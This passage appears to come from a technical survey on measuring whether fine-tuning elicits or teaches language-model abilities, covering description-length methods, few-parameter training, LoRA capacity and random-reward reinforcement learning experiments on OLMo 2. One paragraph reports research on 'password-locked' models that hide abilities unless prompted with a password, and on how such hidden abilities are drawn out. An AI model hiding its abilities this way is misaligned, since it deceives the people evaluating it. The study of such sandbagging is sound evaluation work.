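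In Donoway and colleagues' model of teaching, the learner must pick up many parts separately. Suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated facts, each training example teaches one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves 2 bits whenever it comes up. After 20 examples, the learner still lacks most of the facts, so its loss on new questions has hardly fallen and EDL is only about 0.18 bits per example. EDL peaks at about 0.60 bits per example after around 180 examples, then falls to 0.20 by 1,000 examples because most of the later ones repeat facts the learner already knows. With hypothesis collapse, EDL per example falls from the start, so they treat an initial rise as a sign of teaching.

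Learning the format of the answers can obscure this pattern. Suppose every label begins with "The answer is", which takes an untrained model 10 bits to encode, and the model learns to expect the phrase after five examples. This adds 50 bits to EDL, far more than the 3.6 bits in the first case above. Because these bits all come from the first five examples, EDL per example also falls at first, even if the model goes on to learn something new. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the label that contains the answer, though the model may still have to learn that this part should be a single letter.

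### Experiments with few bits and few parameters

Another way to limit what a model can learn is to train very few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained a small number of randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered in models of several sizes and families, including reasoning models.

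This puts a firmer limit on learning than EDL does. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 1,600 bits, whatever the training data. Their positions carry no information about the task because they were picked at random. But "up to 50%" describes the best cases, and some of the gap may come from format. If a pretrained model loses half its points by answering in the wrong format, a tiny change that corrects the format could recover them.

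A related method changes many weights at once, but only along a few random directions. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) applied it to a very small BERT model on SST-2, the film-review task. The method could change 413,314 of the model's 4.4 million parameters. Training switched abruptly from failure to success as the number of directions increased. With image-recognition networks of nearly equal size, a task with 100 categories needed more directions than one with 10. The number needed therefore depends on the task, and a low number may only mean the task is easy. The paper warns against extending its result from one small language model to large ones.

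*Bits That Count* (2026) measured EDL on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. A few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information.

The most informative experiments changed what a model knew before fine-tuning. In one that Donoway and colleagues describe, researchers first taught a model multiplication using operator notation. After this training, a task that had shown the teaching pattern, in which EDL per example rises at first, showed the eliciting pattern instead. This is causal evidence that prior knowledge produces the eliciting pattern, but it doesn't prove that a model showing this pattern must have had prior knowledge.

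LoRA, a widely used method of fine-tuning, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights, the adapter can be the product of a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 one, which leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that such adapters can store what typical fine-tuning datasets contain, but perform worse than full fine-tuning when a dataset exceeds their capacity.

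Donoway and colleagues report that adapters fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter when fine-tuning elicits an ability, and at more than 1 bit when it teaches one. For an adapter with a million trainable parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits for eliciting an ability and over a million for teaching one. Teaching the model multiplication beforehand lowered the threshold by a factor of 10 to 100.

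Limited storage could explain the threshold for teaching. *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that adapters store a couple of bits per trainable parameter, and *How much can language models memorize?* estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for entire GPT-style models. But an adapter that holds only 0.1 bits per parameter is far below capacity, so something else must limit it when it only has to elicit an ability. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the thresholds open.

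### A latent ability or an easy rule

Suppose a model answers varied chemistry questions correctly after fine-tuning with an EDL of 3.6 bits. That is far too little information to contain the chemistry, so the labels can't have taught it. The model probably learned it in pretraining, but it could also have learned it from the fine-tuning questions. The online code counts bits only for the labels, so if the questions include long passages about chemistry, the model could learn facts from them without adding to the EDL.

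The argument fails if a short rule solves the task. If the correct option is always the longest, for example, a model could learn this from a few labels and reach a very low loss without knowing any chemistry. EDL would then be as low as if the model had already known the answers. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL measures only how much predictions improve, and that this improvement can come from understanding, pattern matching or statistical shortcuts.

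The shape of the EDL curve also doesn't reliably show whether a model learned a task from its labels or could already do it. In the paper's model of teaching, EDL per example rises because the task has many separate parts. A model that learned one simple rule entirely from its labels would show a falling curve, much like a model that already knew the rule. Low EDL on a varied task, where no short rule would work, is therefore much better evidence of a latent ability than low EDL on a narrow task.

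To test whether the low EDL comes from an easy solution or from pretraining, researchers could run the same fine-tuning on a model pretrained without any text about chemistry. If this model reached the same accuracy with an equally low EDL, the task would have an easy solution. If it needed far more bits, the difference would have to come from pretraining. The multiplication experiment did the reverse, adding knowledge to a model instead of leaving it out.

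A low EDL can also mean that fine-tuning didn't improve the model. If the model's loss stays at 2 bits per label throughout training, its EDL is zero. The model may lack the ability, or training may have failed to bring it out. Researchers therefore need to report how much the model improved as well as how many bits it learned.

Models with deliberately hidden abilities offer a direct test of EDL, because researchers know that the ability is there. If EDL identifies latent abilities, it should be low for these models. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used such models, including "password-locked" ones, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal states, did not. On a code-writing task with another kind of hidden ability, only fine-tuning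 worked.

Eliciting an ability and teaching one are also less distinct than the words suggest. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) tracked what happened to models' abilities during fine-tuning in controlled settings. When a model already had a relevant ability, fine-tuning produced a slightly altered version of it. Removing a few weights or neurons could make the model use the original ability again and lose the altered version. In such cases, most of the ability comes from pretraining, but the fine-tuned model still does something that the pretrained one did not.

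### Random rewards as a probe

Training a model on correct labels always leaves some doubt about what the model learned from them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this doubt by using a training signal that contains no information about which answers are correct.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own responses, a program rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded responses more probable. The program normally rewards correct answers, but in random-reward training it decides at random whether to reward each response. Shao and colleagues had reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2026) that even random rewards can make some models better at mathematics, which set off a dispute about the cause.

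Mao and colleagues had the model write four responses to each question. Their method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become +1, −1, +1 and −1, so training makes the first and third responses more probable and the other two less probable. If all four rewards are equal, they cause no change. When coin tosses decide the rewards, each change is as likely as its opposite, so the changes average out to zero over many runs. They don't cancel exactly within a single run, so the model drifts in directions that depend on what it tends to write, and some runs may drift towards better answers.

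To show that the rewards contain no information about correctness, Mao and colleagues imagine two runs with the same coin tosses but different answer keys. Training never uses the key, so both runs produce exactly the same model. Any improvement must come from the model, the text of the questions, or chance.

They use this kind of training to estimate what they call reachability, the highest average score that any allowed training procedure can reach from a given starting model within a fixed budget:

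Reach(θ₀) = max over A of E[J(A(θ₀))]

Here θ₀ is the starting model, A is a training procedure that doesn't use the answer key, J is the score on the task, and E is the average over random choices made in training. The paper uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no procedure attains the highest value. Random-reward training doesn't use the answer key, so its average score is a lower bound on reachability.

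The main experiments used copies of OLMo 2 7B saved during training. Its pretraining covered 3,896 billion tokens (words and parts of words). A later stage, mid-training, used 50 billion tokens of selected text, including arithmetic problems similar to those in the test. The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems, kept 200 for testing, and gave each copy 500 steps of reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracies in percent and mean gains in percentage points, from four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones.

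| Training so far (tokens) | Before | Correct rewards, mean gain | Correct rewards, best run | Random rewards, mean gain | Random rewards, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5 | +0.4 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | +1.8 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | +27.6 | 55.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5 | +79.5 | 90.5 | +4.3 | 13.0 |
| Mid-training, 5 billion | 13.5 | +85.9 | 100.0 | +26.8 | 77.5 |
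| Mid-training, 13 billion | 19.0 | +80.4 | 100.0 | −11.8 | 20.0 |
| Mid-training, 21 billion | 26.0 | +73.5 | 100.0 | +13.3 | 89.5 |
| Mid-training, 50 billion | 20.5 | +78.9 | 100.0 | −6.7 | 23.5 |

Mao and colleagues divide this development into three stages. At first the model is "dormant", and neither correct nor random rewards help. It then becomes "receptive", meaning that correct rewards help but random ones do little. In mid-training it becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught, and random rewards can also produce large gains.

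A model's current accuracy may poorly predict the accuracy it can reach with training. The copies saved after 462 and 839 billion tokens of pretraining both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning, but the best run with correct rewards reached 8.5% from the earlier copy and 55% from the later one. All four runs scored higher when started from the later copy, though four pairs are too few for statistical significance.

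The two copies may have differed before training in a way that the 3.5% doesn't capture. That score comes from each model's single most likely response, whereas training uses four responses to each question, drawn at random. If each response is correct 3.5% of the time, all four are wrong for 87% of questions, and correct rewards have no effect on those questions. A model whose random responses are right slightly more often would receive many more useful updates.

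The stages also depend on the task. On questions that require looking up and combining facts given in the prompt, correct rewards raised the 462-billion-token copy from 3% to about 97%, but the same copy was still "dormant" on arithmetic.

### Average runs and best runs

The evidence for the third stage is much weaker in the averages than in the best runs. Across all 12 mid-training copies, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining, which Mao and colleagues count as a weak response. The mean gain exceeded 10 points in only three copies. The spread clearly changed, with 15 of 96 runs ending at 50% accuracy or higher in mid-training, compared with none of 200 during pretraining.

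Reachability is defined by average performance, so the best run doesn't estimate it. Choosing the best run also uses the correct answers, because someone has to score every run to find it. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one run out of eight introduces at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the answers, and they point out that even one bit can separate an excellent model from a useless one. For the copy saved 13 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on average, but the best run gained one point. The three-bit limit for choosing among eight models is close to the EDL of 3.6 bits in the multiple-choice example, where the labels were used to select one of the model's existing ways to respond.

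The answers also had an influence before these runs began, because the researchers chose the learning rate and another setting after 1,224 exploratory runs. Their proof covers what happens during a run with fixed settings, not how they chose those settings.

The theory also supports the three stages less than Mao and colleagues suggest. Their inequality compares random rewards with the best procedure that ignores the answer key. Training with correct rewards uses the answer key, so the inequality does not prove their claim that correct rewards help at least as much as random ones. That claim, if proved, would make the order of the stages unsurprising.

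### The dispute over the cause

Contamination is one explanation for gains under random rewards. If the pretraining data included the test questions, further training may only make the model more likely to repeat memorised answers. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2026) found signs of contamination in Qwen2.5, one of the models that had improved. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. Yan and colleagues (2026) traced such gains to middle layers that retrieve memorised answers.

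Mao and colleagues also used newly generated problems and still saw large gains in some runs, so recalling specific answers can't be the whole explanation. The models may still have learned the general method from similar problems in mid-training. A probe of latent ability is supposed to detect that kind of knowledge, so this possibility doesn't count against it.

Shao and colleagues suspected the training algorithm, GRPO, instead. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, and they proposed that this favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability. But clipping never took effect in an earlier set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues, and the score in one run with random rewards still rose from 16% to 85.5%. Large gains can therefore occur without clipping, though it may affect how stable training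 is.

Peter Chen and colleagues (2025) offered a third explanation, that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. To test whether this was a sufficient explanation, Mao and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo 2 on the same responses with the same random rewards. One copy was from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They repeated this 16 times with responses written by each copy. In the table, the alternative score ignores anything the model writes after it starts a new question.

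| Responses written by | Copy trained | Before | Mean gain | Best run | Alternative score, before | Alternative score, mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 41.5 | 28.8 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 | 14.5 | 38.4 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 | 41.5 | 21.2 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 | 14.5 | 39.3 |

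The mid-training copy had larger mean gains with either set of responses. Both copies had the same number of rewarded mistakes, so that number can't explain the difference. But a few large successes account for much of the average. With responses from the end of pretraining, the mid-training copy gained more in only 6 of 16 pairs and gained less in 9. Only one of the six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It showed that the mid-training copy changed more, whether for better or worse.

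The copy from the end of pretraining often answered the question and then invented another one, and the main scoring method could take a number from the invented question as the answer. The alternative score ignores this extra text. By that score, the copy's starting accuracy was 41.5%, well above the mid-training copy's 14.5%, so much of its ability was already visible in its responses. Some of its 79.5-point gain under correct rewards may come from learning to stop after the answer. Random rewards lowered this copy's alternative score and raised the mid-training copy's.

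In another experiment, the researchers trained the copy of the model from the end of mid-training with random rewards, sometimes replacing the arithmetic questions with unrelated questions or random tokens. They always tested it on real arithmetic problems, on which it scored about 20.5% before this training.

| Training text | Runs | Mean after | Best run | Rose by over 10 points | Fell by over 10 points |
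|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions with the usual instruction | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 3 | 18 |
| Unrelated questions with the instruction | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

Large gains didn't require real arithmetic questions, but they occurred only when the prompts included the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Mao and colleagues interpret the instruction as a cue for the model to use abilities relevant to the task. With random tokens and the instruction, three times as many runs fell sharply as rose sharply, so the cue seems to make training change the model more without improving it on average. The random tokens used with and without the instruction were also drawn from slightly different sets, so the instruction may not account for the whole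 difference.

Changes in how the model presents its answers probably account for some of the successful runs. The prompt asked for the final answer on a separate line after a marker. All 15 mid-training runs that ended at 50% or higher under the main scoring method fell below 50% when the researchers required that format, and 11 fell to zero. In one run, trained on the unrelated questions, the model had dropped the marker and wrote out its calculation in sentences. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards may simply lead a model to a better way of producing answers. They suggest checking whether the improved models answer consistently when the same question is reworded.
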